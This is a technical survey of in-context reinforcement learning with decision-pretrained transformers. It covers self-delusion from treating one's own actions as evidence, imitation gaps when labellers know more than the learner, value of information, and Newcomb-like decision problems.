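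The guarantee requires only that the model predict rewards well. The model may respond to the order of past rewards and need not correspond to any prior over tasks, so it can fail an invariance test and still have provably low regret. The proof does not apply to a DPT, which predicts best actions instead of rewards, but it shows that effective exploration does not require strict Bayesian consistency.

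### Contexts that the network gathers itself

In online use, a DPT's errors can lead it to contexts it has had little training on. Wang and colleagues treat this mismatch as *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the data it later has to predict.

Their remedy is to mix the network's own records into its training. The first 50 of 130 training rounds used only contexts gathered by a fixed rule, and the rest used the mixture. They generated new records in every round instead of reusing old ones, because the network's behaviour changes as it trains.

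This mixed training lowered regret on new tasks in linear bandits and in a stock-ordering problem. It also helped when applied to the original DPT design in a bandit with 20 arms. Results were similar when the fixed rule supplied 10%, 33% or 66% of the contexts in the later rounds, but worse at 90%. Replacing the fixed rule with UCB, or with an equal mixture of the two, made little difference to final performance.

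Mixed training makes a finite network more accurate in the contexts it will reach. It does not change the rule an ideal network would learn, since the network's own records are compliant too. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that training should not oscillate as the network keeps changing its own data. They saw no oscillation, but their argument assumes a network flexible enough to represent the ideal rule.

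Researchers compared trained networks with the ideal decision rule for the networks' training loss. The networks' decisions were close to the rule's but not identical, and the differences grew as the number of possible tasks increased. In bandits, the researchers compared the rewards of the chosen arms, so the measured difference could be small even if the action probabilities differed considerably.

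Chen and colleagues trained their DPT on contexts from another policy and did not test a network with mixed training. Such a network might be closer to Thompson sampling in online use. There is less reason to expect it to pass the invariance tests, because its own actions, like the other policy's, would not produce sorted or artificially noisy records.

### What a rough posterior sampler will do

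The broad predictions of posterior sampling hold up well on tasks like those in training. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* predicts that performance will improve as the context grows, because the posterior concentrates on the true task. A second prediction is that a network whose actions are sampled will try uncertain options early and mostly abandon them as evidence against them builds up. Both predictions require only approximate updating, and the bandit experiments support both over a few hundred pulls.

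Predictions that depend on exact probabilities are much less reliable. If the posterior gives an arm an 18% chance of being best, a trained network will probably try it sometimes, but not necessarily 18% of the time. Very small probabilities are a particular concern because the difference between 1% and 0.01% hardly affects the training loss or a short test, but it determines whether the network tries a neglected arm within a hundred pulls or within ten thousand. Guarantees about long-run regret are unreliable for the same reason.

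An approximate posterior sampler can also have dispositions that an exact one cannot. Someone who controls the network's evidence could change its choices by reordering the same results, or by replacing steady rewards with erratic ones that have the same average. Tests that measure only regret on ordinary tasks would not detect this, because they don't compare the network's choices across two versions of the same evidence.

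## Whether the model treats its own past actions as evidence

When a DPT acts for itself, its context fills with its own actions and their results. The results are evidence about the task, but whether the actions are also evidence depends on who chose them. If an expert who knows the task pulls arm 4, that is a good reason to think arm 4 is best. But if the network pulled arm 4 because of a random draw, only the reward is evidence. A network trained on experts' records may still treat its own actions as evidence about the task, as if a knowledgeable expert had chosen them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

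### The prize and the frog

Their example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every record ends with a prize.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

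Now the model has to choose for itself. It has no information about the prize, so it samples a box from its own prediction, and box 1 comes up. Write $\tau$ for the number of the box with the prize and $a$ for the chosen box. If the model updates on its choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\tau=1 \mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1.$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to a prize, and it would have done the same after choosing box 2. The real chance is 1/2 in both cases.

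The remedy is to treat the model's choice as an *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which sets the action from outside and cuts its link with its usual causes. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's did not depend on where the prize was, so $P(\tau=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))$ stays at 1/2, and so does the predicted chance of a prize.

The general formulas differ by one factor. After an action $a$ and a result $o$, the two posteriors are

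$$\text{Conditioning: } P(\tau \mid a,o)=\frac{P(\tau)\,P(a\mid\tau)\,P(o\mid\tau,a)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,P(a\mid\tau')\,P(o\mid\tau',a)}$$

$$\text{Intervening: } P(\tau \mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)=\frac{P(\tau)\,P(o\mid\tau,a)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,P(o\mid\tau',a)}.$$

The factor $P(a\mid\tau)$ is the probability that the expert would choose $a$ in task $\tau$. Treating the action as an intervention removes this factor but keeps the evidence from the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the second formula without referring to causes, because the action only identifies the distribution the result is drawn from.

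Using the second formula requires knowing what causes what. If someone put the prize in the chosen box after the choice, the model would be right to expect a prize, and treating the choice as an intervention would give the same answer.

Ortega and colleagues also derive Thompson sampling from this argument. A model that treats its past actions as interventions can predict the expert's next action by averaging over tasks, weighted by the second posterior. If the expert always takes the best action, sampling from that average is Thompson sampling, as it is for the ideal DPT. Weighting by the first posterior instead would not give Thompson sampling.

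### How the error feeds on itself

In the box game, self-delusion distorts only the forecast because the game ends after one choice, but in a longer task it also affects later choices. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed bandit whose best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and whose other arms each give one with probability 0.25. A noisy expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

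Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and treats the pull as the expert's. This multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any one other arm, by six. A payout then triples the odds and a failure divides them by three. Overall, the odds rise by a factor of 18 after a payout and double after a failure, so the arm looks better either way. If the model instead treats the pull as its own intervention, only the payout or failure changes the odds.

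The published illustration shows three 20-round runs for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the wrong arm 19 times and won only five payouts in total. With intervening, it tried several arms in every run and ended mostly on the best one. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic implies that longer runs would not help the conditioned model. Once it strongly favours a wrong arm, it pulls that arm about six times as often as the best one, and the odds on the wrong arm keep growing on average.

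The problem is smaller when results are very informative. If a single observation identifies the task, an extra factor for the action hardly matters.

A related error occurs when programs learn to drive by imitation. In an example from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), an expert brakes because of a hazard, and the brake indicator lights up. The imitator learns to brake when the light is already on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a *confounder*, a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. In self-delusion, the confounder is the hidden task, which affects both the expert's action and its result.

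### Compliant contexts

Whether a DPT is prone to self-delusion depends on who chose the actions in its context, not on the fact that its labels come from an expert who knows the task. Wang and colleagues point out that the training data keep the actions in the context separate from the actions the network has to predict. The expert supplies only the actions to be predicted.

The compliance condition of Lee and colleagues concerns exactly this. In symbols, it requires

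$$P(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1},\tau)=P(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1}).$$

Random play, UCB and Thompson sampling meet the condition, but an expert who knows the task does not. When the condition holds, the factor $P(a\mid\tau)$ cancels from the first formula, as it does in the proof of the equivalence theorem, so conditioning on past actions gives the same result as intervening on them.

In the training data, a context action by itself never helped to predict the label, so an ideal network gives it no weight, whether a random program or the network chose it. The network therefore needs no special mechanism for causal reasoning and does not need to distinguish its own actions from others.

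This is also why the choice among compliant sources makes no difference to the ideal network, which Lee and colleagues state formally as Proposition 6.4. If the training distributions $P^1$ and $P^2$ differ only in their compliant sources, and both sources can produce the same set of contexts, then

$$P^1(a^* \mid s,D,\xi)=P^2(a^* \mid s,D,\xi)$$

for every input, where $\xi$ is the theoretical DPT's list of states and optimal actions from the current episode. Lin and colleagues find the same independence in their own framework, with an exception. If the labels are estimates made from the complete record, the ideal network generally does depend on how the contexts were gathered. For example, an algorithm that hardly ever pulls arm 5 leaves little evidence in its favour, and this affects the labels.

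This training is close to a remedy that Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*. The agent acts on its own predictions, and after each action an expert who knows the task reveals what they would have done. The agent is trained to predict the expert's answer, but only the agent's action goes into the record. The DPT is also trained on answers that are left out of the record, but its recorded actions usually come from another policy.

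Expert demonstrations alone do not allow this, because if the agent picks box 2 where the demonstrator picked box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a different recording does not help, since it may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues stress that a larger dataset would have the same defect, and in 2021 they described learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

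The theoretical DPT does condition on its own actions in one place. Within an episode, the list $\xi$ changes the weight of each task to

$$P(\tau\mid D,\xi)\propto P(\tau\mid D)\prod_i \pi^*_\tau(a_i\mid s_i),$$

which brings back the factor for the actions. In the corridor example, a single step to the left gives all the weight to a goal on the left. This would be self-delusion if the weights were beliefs about the real task. In the proof by Lee and colleagues, however, they are probabilities of which task posterior sampling has *drawn* for this episode, and the agent's actions are good evidence of that. Once the episode ends and the actions move into $D$, they no longer count as evidence.

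### Contexts that favour the best arm

In the non-compliant contexts that Lee and colleagues used for their second bandit model, the actions did contain hidden information about the best arm, because the program gave extra weight to that arm instead of a random one.

The extra weight varied between 10% and 100% of the pulls. On average, the best arm received 64% of the pulls and each of the others 9%, so a single pull is strong evidence of which arm is best. Each arm starts with a 20% chance of being best. After one pull of an arm, an ideal network trained on these contexts would raise that arm's chance to 64% from the pull alone, while an ideal standard DPT would leave it at 20% until it used the reward.

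On fixed records with many expert choices, the second model did well and behaved like LCB, while the standard DPT still resembled Thompson sampling. Avoiding rarely pulled arms makes sense with such records, because an arm that informed players seldom chose is probably poor. Treating actions as evidence is a mistake only when the person or program that chose them had no inside knowledge.

The same habit should cause trouble if the second model collects its own data. Its first pull would be close to a random guess, but it would then treat that arm as probably the best. This is a prediction rather than a finding, since Lee and colleagues compared the models on fixed records.

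The damage may not always be serious. The noisy demonstrations that Polubarov and colleagues used as contexts were not compliant either, yet their large network still improved when it started from an empty context on most groups of training tasks. Its observations and rewards may have been informative enough to outweigh any false evidence from its own actions.

### Algorithm distillation with part of the history missing

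In algorithm distillation (AD), the actions in the context come from a source algorithm that does not know the task in advance. This is compliant if the context goes back to the start of the learning history, as it does in Lin and colleagues' definition of AD, because everything the source has learned then comes from experience that the network can also see.

Laskin and colleagues instead trained on randomly chosen segments of the histories. By the start of a segment, the source may already have played hundreds of episodes, and its weights contain what it learned from them, so its actions depend on the task in ways that can't be explained from the context alone. In the formula that Ma and colleagues derive for the ideal AD network, the posterior depends on the probability of the whole context, including the actions. When the early history is missing, the factors for the actions no longer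 cancel, so the actions affect the posterior.

The earlier bandit with a safe arm and a risky arm shows how large the effect could be. Suppose most stretches begin after the source has identified the kind of task, and that from then on it picks the better arm 95% of the time. The network is then given one risky pull that failed. If the choice to pull the risky arm carried no information, the probability of a good task would fall from 30% to 4.5%. But the trained source's choice multiplies the odds of a good task by 19, while the failure divides them by only nine, so the probability rises to 47.5%.

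At the start of a new task, the only pull in the context is one the network made without any information about the task. In training, most contexts this short came from the middle of a history, where earlier results would have informed the pull. An ideal AD network would therefore tend to overrate whatever it tried first.

The actions could also reveal how competent the source was at that point. A direct route suggests a later stage of training than aimless wandering does. This could help explain why AD improved sooner when Laskin and colleagues gave it better episodes. But better episodes contain more rewards as well as better actions, so the experiment does not separate the two kinds of evidence.

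Self-delusion in AD is thus inferred from how its training data are made, and neither Laskin and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested for it. Ma and colleagues' interrupted bandit would be a good test. After the interruption, UCB still used the results of its first 50 pulls, but a network with a short window no longer had access to them. In training, UCB's later choices could therefore serve as evidence of which arms had done well. If the network treats its own choices as the same kind of evidence, it should repeat its first arm after an interruption more often than the rewards justify, but the published graphs show only regret.

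A similar gap affects one version of the DPT. Lee and colleagues list PPO among the compliant sources, which is correct for its complete history. But in their Dark Room experiment with PPO data, each context was only 100 steps long, the length of one episode. A well-trained PPO agent heads for the goal from its first step because of what it learned in earlier episodes, which the context leaves out. This DPT still performed about as well as the original. In Dark Room, finding no reward on a square permanently rules it out as the goal, so a false belief about the goal does not last long.

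### The padlock experiment

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced self-delusion and then reduced it. In their game, a padlock with 15 two-way switches opens when the switches match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five vary randomly between games.

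The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and so never needed more than 15 flips. A small transformer could learn the ten fixed digits from these games, but not the last five. Whenever an expert flipped one of the last five switches, the flip put it in the right position. A network that treats its own flips the same way will predict that the padlock will open after one attempt.

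Douglas and colleagues explain the result with a smaller padlock that has three unknown switches. If the network flips all three in turn, the padlock passes through only four of the eight possible combinations, but the network predicts success with a probability close to 100%.

Delusion was measured as the relative entropy between the network's predictions of success and the true probabilities. After training on expert games, the network scored 1.3863, the same as a network that was certain of success when the real chance was one in four. It was then trained further on games it had played itself, which were marked as failures if the padlock stayed shut.

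| Training | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.28% |
| Expert games, then the network's own games | 0.1773 | 17.05% |
| Random games only | Not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining made the network's forecasts much more realistic, cutting the delusion measure to about an eighth of its earlier value, but the success rate hardly changed. A player who sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once tries six of the 32 remaining combinations, which opens about 19% of padlocks. Neither version of the network did that well, and retraining did not teach it to search through the combinations.

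The forecasts improved because the network's own flips did not depend on the hidden digits, so the frequency of success after a given series of flips in its own games is the true frequency. Training a model on its own records would also work for the boxes. Half of its choices would reveal a frog, and the trained model would predict a prize half the time. Unlike counterfactual teaching, this method needs no expert, but it needs real feedback and a hidden state that varies independently of the model's actions. The mixed training of Wang and colleagues also uses a network's own records, but it addresses unfamiliar contexts, not self-delusion, since their contexts were compliant from the start.

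Douglas and colleagues describe a second error, in which a model misjudges its own *future* actions. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The training games come from random players, who win only a quarter of the time after a first diamond, so only a third of the winning games begin with one. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, as if a random player would finish the game, although the model itself would go on to choose the other two diamonds and win.

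Repeatedly training the model on its own winning games also corrects this. Under the rule Douglas and colleagues analyse, the probability of a first diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on towards 1.

### Why this is not evidential decision theory

Self-delusion is a mistaken update on an action that the model has already taken. It differs from evidential decision theory (EDT), which also treats an agent's actions as evidence but compares actions the agent has not yet taken. Self-delusion can occur even in a model that never compares outcomes.

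In the box game, the model's delusion changes its forecast but not which action EDT or CDT recommends. The deluded model is certain of a prize whichever box it picks, so an EDT agent with the same beliefs would be indifferent between the boxes. A CDT agent would give each box a 1/2 chance of a prize and would also be indifferent.

An EDT agent also has no reason to make the mistake. If it knows that it picked a box by tossing a coin, it knows that its pick is unrelated to the prize, so it assigns a probability of 1/2 to a prize given that pick. The deluded model gets a different answer because it applies statistics about experts to itself. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is related to the prize because the forecast is about that agent.

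Treating its past actions as interventions does not make a network a causal decision theorist. Neither a DPT's training loss nor its rule for choosing an action includes an expected utility. At the start of the safe-or-risky bandit, a causal decision theorist with only one pull would always play safe, whereas an ideal DPT that has the same beliefs and samples its actions would take the risky arm 30% of the time.

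## Labels from someone who knows the answer, and choice under uncertainty

Self-delusion requires a mistaken belief, but a DPT can also choose badly when it has drawn the right conclusions from its context. Each training label is the best action for someone who knows the task. When the task is uncertain, a different action may have the highest expected reward, and that action may never appear as a label.

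### Three drugs

Donald Regan and Frank Jackson each presented a version of a standard example in philosophy. Mason (2013) quotes Jackson's in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

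Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and the outcomes have these values:

| | B is the cure | C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

A labeller who knows the cure writes "B" in half of the training tasks and "C" in the other half, but never "A". With an empty context, the ideal DPT therefore gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each. Its expected value is 50, whereas always choosing A would give 90. The labeller gets 100, but only by using information that the network lacks.

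Greedy choice doesn't help, because B and C are tied and each is worth 50. Changing the sampling temperature doesn't help either, because a probability of zero stays at zero. The output contains no information about A's value, since the labels would be the same whether A were worth 1 or 99. A real network never outputs exactly zero, but every training example pushes A's probability down.

Some evidence about the cure reduces the loss without removing it. If the context makes B 80% likely to be the cure, greedy choice is worth 80 and sampling is worth 68, both less than A's 90. Greedy choice matches A when B is 90% likely to be the cure, and sampling matches it only at about 95%.

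Jackson concludes that Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. On the opposing view, which Mason calls objectivism, the right act is the one that would in fact have the best consequences. Fred Feldman accepts this even in a case with the same structure as Jill's. A DPT's labels follow the objectivist standard. Mason allows that objectivist verdicts are useful afterwards, for instance if Jill learns that blood type determines which drug works and wants to do better next time. But they are poor guides for someone who doesn't yet have the information.

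Mason (2017), in *Do the Right Thing*, adds that making the best choice under uncertainty does not mean trying to pick the option most likely to be objectively right. Greedy choice from a DPT's probabilities essentially picks that option.

The problem arises even if the labeller is not certain. If a laboratory result identifies the cure with 95% accuracy, the drug it identifies is worth 95 to the labeller, so the label is still never A, and a network without the result still expects 50. If the result were only 85% accurate, the labeller would choose A every time and the network would learn to hedge. The problem comes from any decisive information that the labeller has and the network lacks, whether about drugs or, in other problems, about a predictor's reliability.

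### The imitation gap

Researchers who train agents to copy experts have met the same difficulty. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, study a student that learns from a teacher who sees more. Write $f(S)$ for the part of the full situation $S$ that the student can see. They prove that a student trained with cross-entropy ends up with the policy

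$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\right],$$

the average of the teacher's policy over all the situations that look the same to the student. The ideal DPT is a special case, with the context and query state as $o$ and the hidden task as the rest of $S$. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*.

Their Poisoned Doors task closely resembles the drug case. An agent faces four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1, but opening it requires a ten-digit code in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. The code is the same in every episode, so the agent can learn it during training. The other three doors are unlocked. In each episode, one of them, chosen at random, gives 2 and the other two give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it at once. A perfect imitator opens one of the three unlocked doors at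 random, for an average of −2/3, while an agent without the expert's knowledge does best by entering the code and earning 1.

In the experiment, imitation scored −0.59. Weihs and colleagues tried many training settings and estimated the best result from ten settings chosen at random, which may explain why the score is slightly above −2/3. Reinforcement learning from rewards alone scored 0, the reward for a wrong code. With 59,049 possible codes, an agent is unlikely to find the right one by luck. Methods that combined imitation and rewards in a fixed way scored −0.17.

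Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, earned the full reward of 1. It trains a second output only to imitate the expert, using what the student can see. The main policy also learns by imitation where this output predicts the expert well, but learns from rewards where it predicts badly, because there the expert is probably using hidden information. A DPT imitates the labeller everywhere.

Another of their experiments varied how much more the teacher could see than the student. A reward lay in one corner of a square grid, and the student could see only the squares near it. The student was close to optimal when the teacher had the same field of view, but did much worse when the teacher's view was even slightly wider. The widest differences did not always produce the worst students, so the size of the difference only roughly predicts how much worse the student does.

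### Paying for information

Some actions are useful only for what they reveal. Suppose Jill can order a test that identifies the cure with certainty and costs 5. Testing first and then prescribing the right drug is worth 95, more than A's 90. The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by choosing after it has the information instead of before. Here it is 10, twice the cost of the test. But a labeller who already knows the cure never orders the test, so the ideal DPT doesn't order it either.

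Posterior sampling has the same limitation, because it draws a task and then acts as if that task were certain, with nothing left to learn. It explores well in ordinary bandits because the arms that might be best are also the arms it needs to learn about. But it never chooses an action that isn't best in any task, however informative that action would be.

Weihs and colleagues tested this with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava, which ends the episode. In the dark version, the agent sees nothing until it presses a light switch, after which the lights stay on. The expert follows the shortest path whether or not the lights are on, so it never presses the switch. A second pair of tasks has walls instead of lava, and bumping into them only wastes time. The highest possible reward is 1.

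| Training | Lava, lit | Lava, dark | Walls, lit | Walls, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Imitation only | 0.88 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Fixed combinations of both | 0.94 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| ADVISOR | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The dark lava grid was smaller than the lit one, 15 squares across instead of 25, so its size does not explain the failures. The imitators had perfect directions for every step of training but could not work out which direction applied. These agents were not DPTs and did not carry experience from one episode to the next. The averaging argument still applies to a DPT, and more episodes would not help an ideal DPT because its probability of using the switch would be zero in all of them.

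Posterior sampling also explores when there is no time left to use what it learns. If the bandit with a safe arm and a risky arm lasts only one round, the expected cost is

$$0.30\times(0.50-0.34)=0.048.$$

The same rule explores too little when more rounds remain. With two rounds left, playing safe twice yields an expected reward of 1.00, while trying the risky arm and staying with it only after a success yields 0.92. With three rounds left, trying the risky arm first and then playing optimally yields 1.514, against 1.500 for playing safe throughout. An agent that maximised expected total reward would therefore start with the risky arm when at least three rounds remained and with the safe arm when fewer did. The ideal DPT starts with the risky arm 30% of the time in both cases, because its probabilities do not depend on how many rounds are left.

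### Agents trained on total reward

An alternative is to train a network on the total reward it earns over all the episodes of a task, as in RL². Pressing the light switch earns no reward itself, but it raises later rewards, so training can reinforce it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, contrast this with supervised training, where in their view the targets already contain the desired update rule. With total reward, the network has to learn for itself how to use the context.

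In theory, the best such network is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning it maximises expected total reward given its prior, including the value of what it learns along the way. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether training produces such a network. They trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits with episodes of 20 pulls, and chose these problems because the optimal policy can be computed. That policy gives each arm a *Gittins index*, a score that includes the benefit of learning more about the arm, and always pulls the arm with the highest score.

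Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each kind of bandit, and the networks earned almost the same rewards as the optimal agent. They compared rewards rather than action probabilities because a bandit can have several optimal policies. They also compared the internal computations by learning one mapping from the optimal agent's internal record, such as its counts of successes and failures, to the network's hidden state, and another in the opposite direction. Outputs computed from the mapped states stayed close to the original outputs. This is stronger evidence than similar regret curves alone, but it covers only small problems and non-transformer networks.

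A Bayes-optimal agent would give Jill's patient drug A, or order the test if one were available. It hedges only because 90 is more than 50, and would gamble if A were worth 49. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as neutral about risk, since only the expected return matters to them. They are also neutral about ambiguity, treating an unfamiliar situation as if they knew the probabilities. Changing the training procedure in that study produced agents sensitive to both. A designer who trains on total reward can therefore choose how cautious an agent should be, whereas labels from an informed expert are the same for every attitude to risk.

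Training on rewards alone may never find the good policy. In the light-switch experiments, agents trained this way had an incentive to press the switch but still scored 0 on the lava grid. They also scored 0 with the lights on, so they failed to find the goal even when they didn't need the switch. In Dark Room, the DPT ended with a higher reward than RL², although RL²'s objective in principle rewards better exploration.

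### Values, weights and preferences

Other training targets change the disposition without giving up recorded data. Lin and colleagues, in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, train a transformer to estimate $Q(D,s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ with context $D$. The target for each estimate is

$$r+\max_{a'}Q(D',s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ the next state and $D'$ the context with the new result added. The trained network always takes the action with the highest estimate.

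Because $D'$ contains the new result, the target can include the value of information. With exact estimates that cover all the remaining rounds, drug A has a value of 90 and drugs B and C each have a value of 50, so the network picks A. The test would have a value of 95. In the two-arm bandit with three rounds left, the risky arm has a value of 1.514 and the safe arm 1.500, so greedy choice explores, although it never does with a DPT's probabilities.

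The experiments show that the method learns well from poor data, but none of them isolates hedging or giving up reward to gain information. In Dark Room, a network trained on random behaviour earned 14.5 on average, and 0.4 without the context. When the target was the reward the recorded player later earned, instead of the best estimated continuation, it earned 9.3, presumably because a random player's later mistakes make good early moves look worse. The method did less well with only expert data on a key-and-door task with very sparse rewards. The main comparison was with a network that predicted the recorded actions, not with a DPT trained on optimal ones.

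Lin and colleagues found that estimated values also introduce error, because their networks could overrate actions that the data did not cover. Taking the maximum makes this worse because it favours actions with inflated estimates. Two changes to the target reduced this overestimation, but adding a standard penalty for overrated actions made no reliable further difference.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) still trains a transformer to predict recorded actions, but weights each one by $\exp(A/\eta)$. The *advantage* $A$ is how much better the action is than the recorded player's average, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. A second transformer estimates the advantages. The resulting model, trained without optimal-action labels, matched Thompson sampling on bandits and was often comparable to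 the DPT.

Whether this method hedges depends on the information used to calculate the weights. Suppose the records come from a doctor who picks one of the three drugs at random, and $\eta=10$. If the advantages are calculated with the cure known, the ideal network prescribes A 27% of the time. This share falls towards zero as $\eta$ shrinks, because the largest weights go to the drug that turned out best, as a DPT's labels do. If the advantages are estimated from an empty context, A looks better than the doctor's average and the other two look worse, so the network prescribes A 96% of the time.

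Learning from preferences raises the same issue. An ideal network from *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* trained on optimal-action labels would still never choose A, but other versions in that study learn directly from comparisons between actions or whole trajectories. If a judge who knows the cure compares the drugs, A beats B when C is the cure and loses to B otherwise. Averaged over the two cases, each drug wins half its comparisons. The comparisons show that A is worse than the cure and better than the poison, but not by how much.

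A judge who makes mistakes can provide more information than a perfect one. The study generates its preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option grows with the difference in reward. If ten points count as one unit, the judge prefers A to B 27% of the time when B is the cure and almost always when C is the cure. A then wins about 63% of its comparisons with B, because the judge sometimes makes mistakes about small differences but hardly ever about large ones. Comparisons of whole trajectories can also give credit for gathering information, since testing and then curing the patient earns 95 points, while settling for A earns 90.

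### The case for posterior sampling

The DPT's disposition is better over many decisions than the discussion so far suggests. Suppose Jill has a long series of patients with the same complaint, and the same drug cures all of them. If she uses posterior sampling, she gives the first patient B or C at random, learns which is the cure, and prescribes it to everyone else. Her total expected regret is 50. If she always prescribes A, her regret is 10 per patient, so posterior sampling has lower expected regret when there are more than five patients.

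Regret guarantees such as Goo and Hong's concern repeated decisions. A network that copies a labeller who knows the answer can therefore choose poorly in a single decision but still learn to choose well over a thousand.

Posterior sampling is also much easier to compute. A Bayes-optimal agent has to consider every result it might see and what it would do next, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of rounds. Posterior sampling only has to solve the one task it has drawn, and a DPT doesn't solve even that one explicitly. It needs no estimate of how many rounds remain, which helps when the user may stop at any time. Training is simpler too, because every example has a definite answer and the network doesn't have to find a rare reward by chance before it can learn.

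This defence depends on being able to add up gains and losses. Patients who die from the first prescription do not benefit from the better treatment of later patients, and Mason suggests that maximising expected value may be the wrong standard when the risks fall mostly on one person. The guarantees for MDPs also assume that what happens in one episode does not affect how the next one starts. If a mistake can end the whole series, as when a robot destroys itself, the agent may have no later episodes in which to recover the loss.

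## Which dispositions pass on in Newcomb-like problems

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking one, so it is not obvious which action is "best". Someone who trains a DPT on such problems has to pick a standard before labelling the optimal actions. The trained network would sometimes adopt the labeller's decision theory, but in other cases it would choose in a way that the labeller never would.

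### Why a disposition may not pass on

The case against simple inheritance has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fits the network's output to a conditional distribution: how often each label occurs with a given context.
2. When the network acts on that distribution, it follows a decision procedure that nobody who supplied the data followed.
3. So neither the optimiser nor the labels alone reveal how the network will choose.

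One objection to the first premise is that trained networks only approximate this distribution, as Chen and colleagues found. Newcomb-like problems add a more serious difficulty. The training records come from games in which the predictor was forecasting the person or program that played them, but when the network plays, the predictor forecasts the network. Even a perfect fit therefore describes how the original players' choices were related to forecasts about them. More records from the same players would not show whether the relation also holds for the network.

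*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) includes an example that supports the second premise. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to one of the two cities, based on a prediction of the traveller's policy, and the traveller dies if they meet. Suppose that half the travellers in the training records always stay and the other half always flee. Death catches all of them. The ideal network trained to imitate them gives each city a probability of 1/2. If it samples its action, Death can only guess, and the network survives half the time. This is the best possible policy, and none of the travellers had it. If the same network chose greedily, it would always choose the same city and always die.

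But the second premise holds only when the choices in the data depended on something the network can't see, such as the kind of predictor or the kind of traveller. It fails for an ideal AD network that sees the source's whole history, because that network copies the source exactly and so has a procedure that a demonstrator had. It also fails for a DPT if every task that fits the context has the same label, because the DPT then reproduces its labeller's choices.

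Lin and colleagues prove that the ideal network reproduces the labeller's action probabilities, averaged over whatever the context leaves uncertain. Anyone who knows the labeller, the prior over tasks and the readout can therefore calculate the network's disposition in advance. The conclusion that the disposition is unpredictable applies only to predictions made from the optimiser and the labels alone. In Newcomb-like problems, the calculation must also include how forecasts depended on the players, and it gives no answer if no training task contained a predictor.

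### Three meanings of the best action

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000. A labeller could use any of three standards.

Under the "best given the contents" standard, the labeller looks inside the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, taking both boxes pays a thousand dollars more, so the label is always "both". The usual DPT recipe leads to this standard if the designer treats the contents of the box as part of the hidden task.

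*Best average reward per action.* The labeller compares the average payoffs of players who took one box and players who took both:

$$\text{one: } 0.9\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000 \qquad \text{both: } 0.1\times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.9\times 1{,}000 = 101{,}000.$$

The label is always "one".

*Best policy.* The labeller compares whole policies, including randomised ones, and uses the best policy's action as the label. Suppose a player takes one box with probability $p$, and the predictor forecasts one box with probability $0.1+0.8p$. The average payoff is then $101{,}000+799{,}000p$, which is highest at $p=1$, so the label is again "one". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses this kind of predictor with prizes of 10 and 1, for which one-boxing is the best policy when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%.

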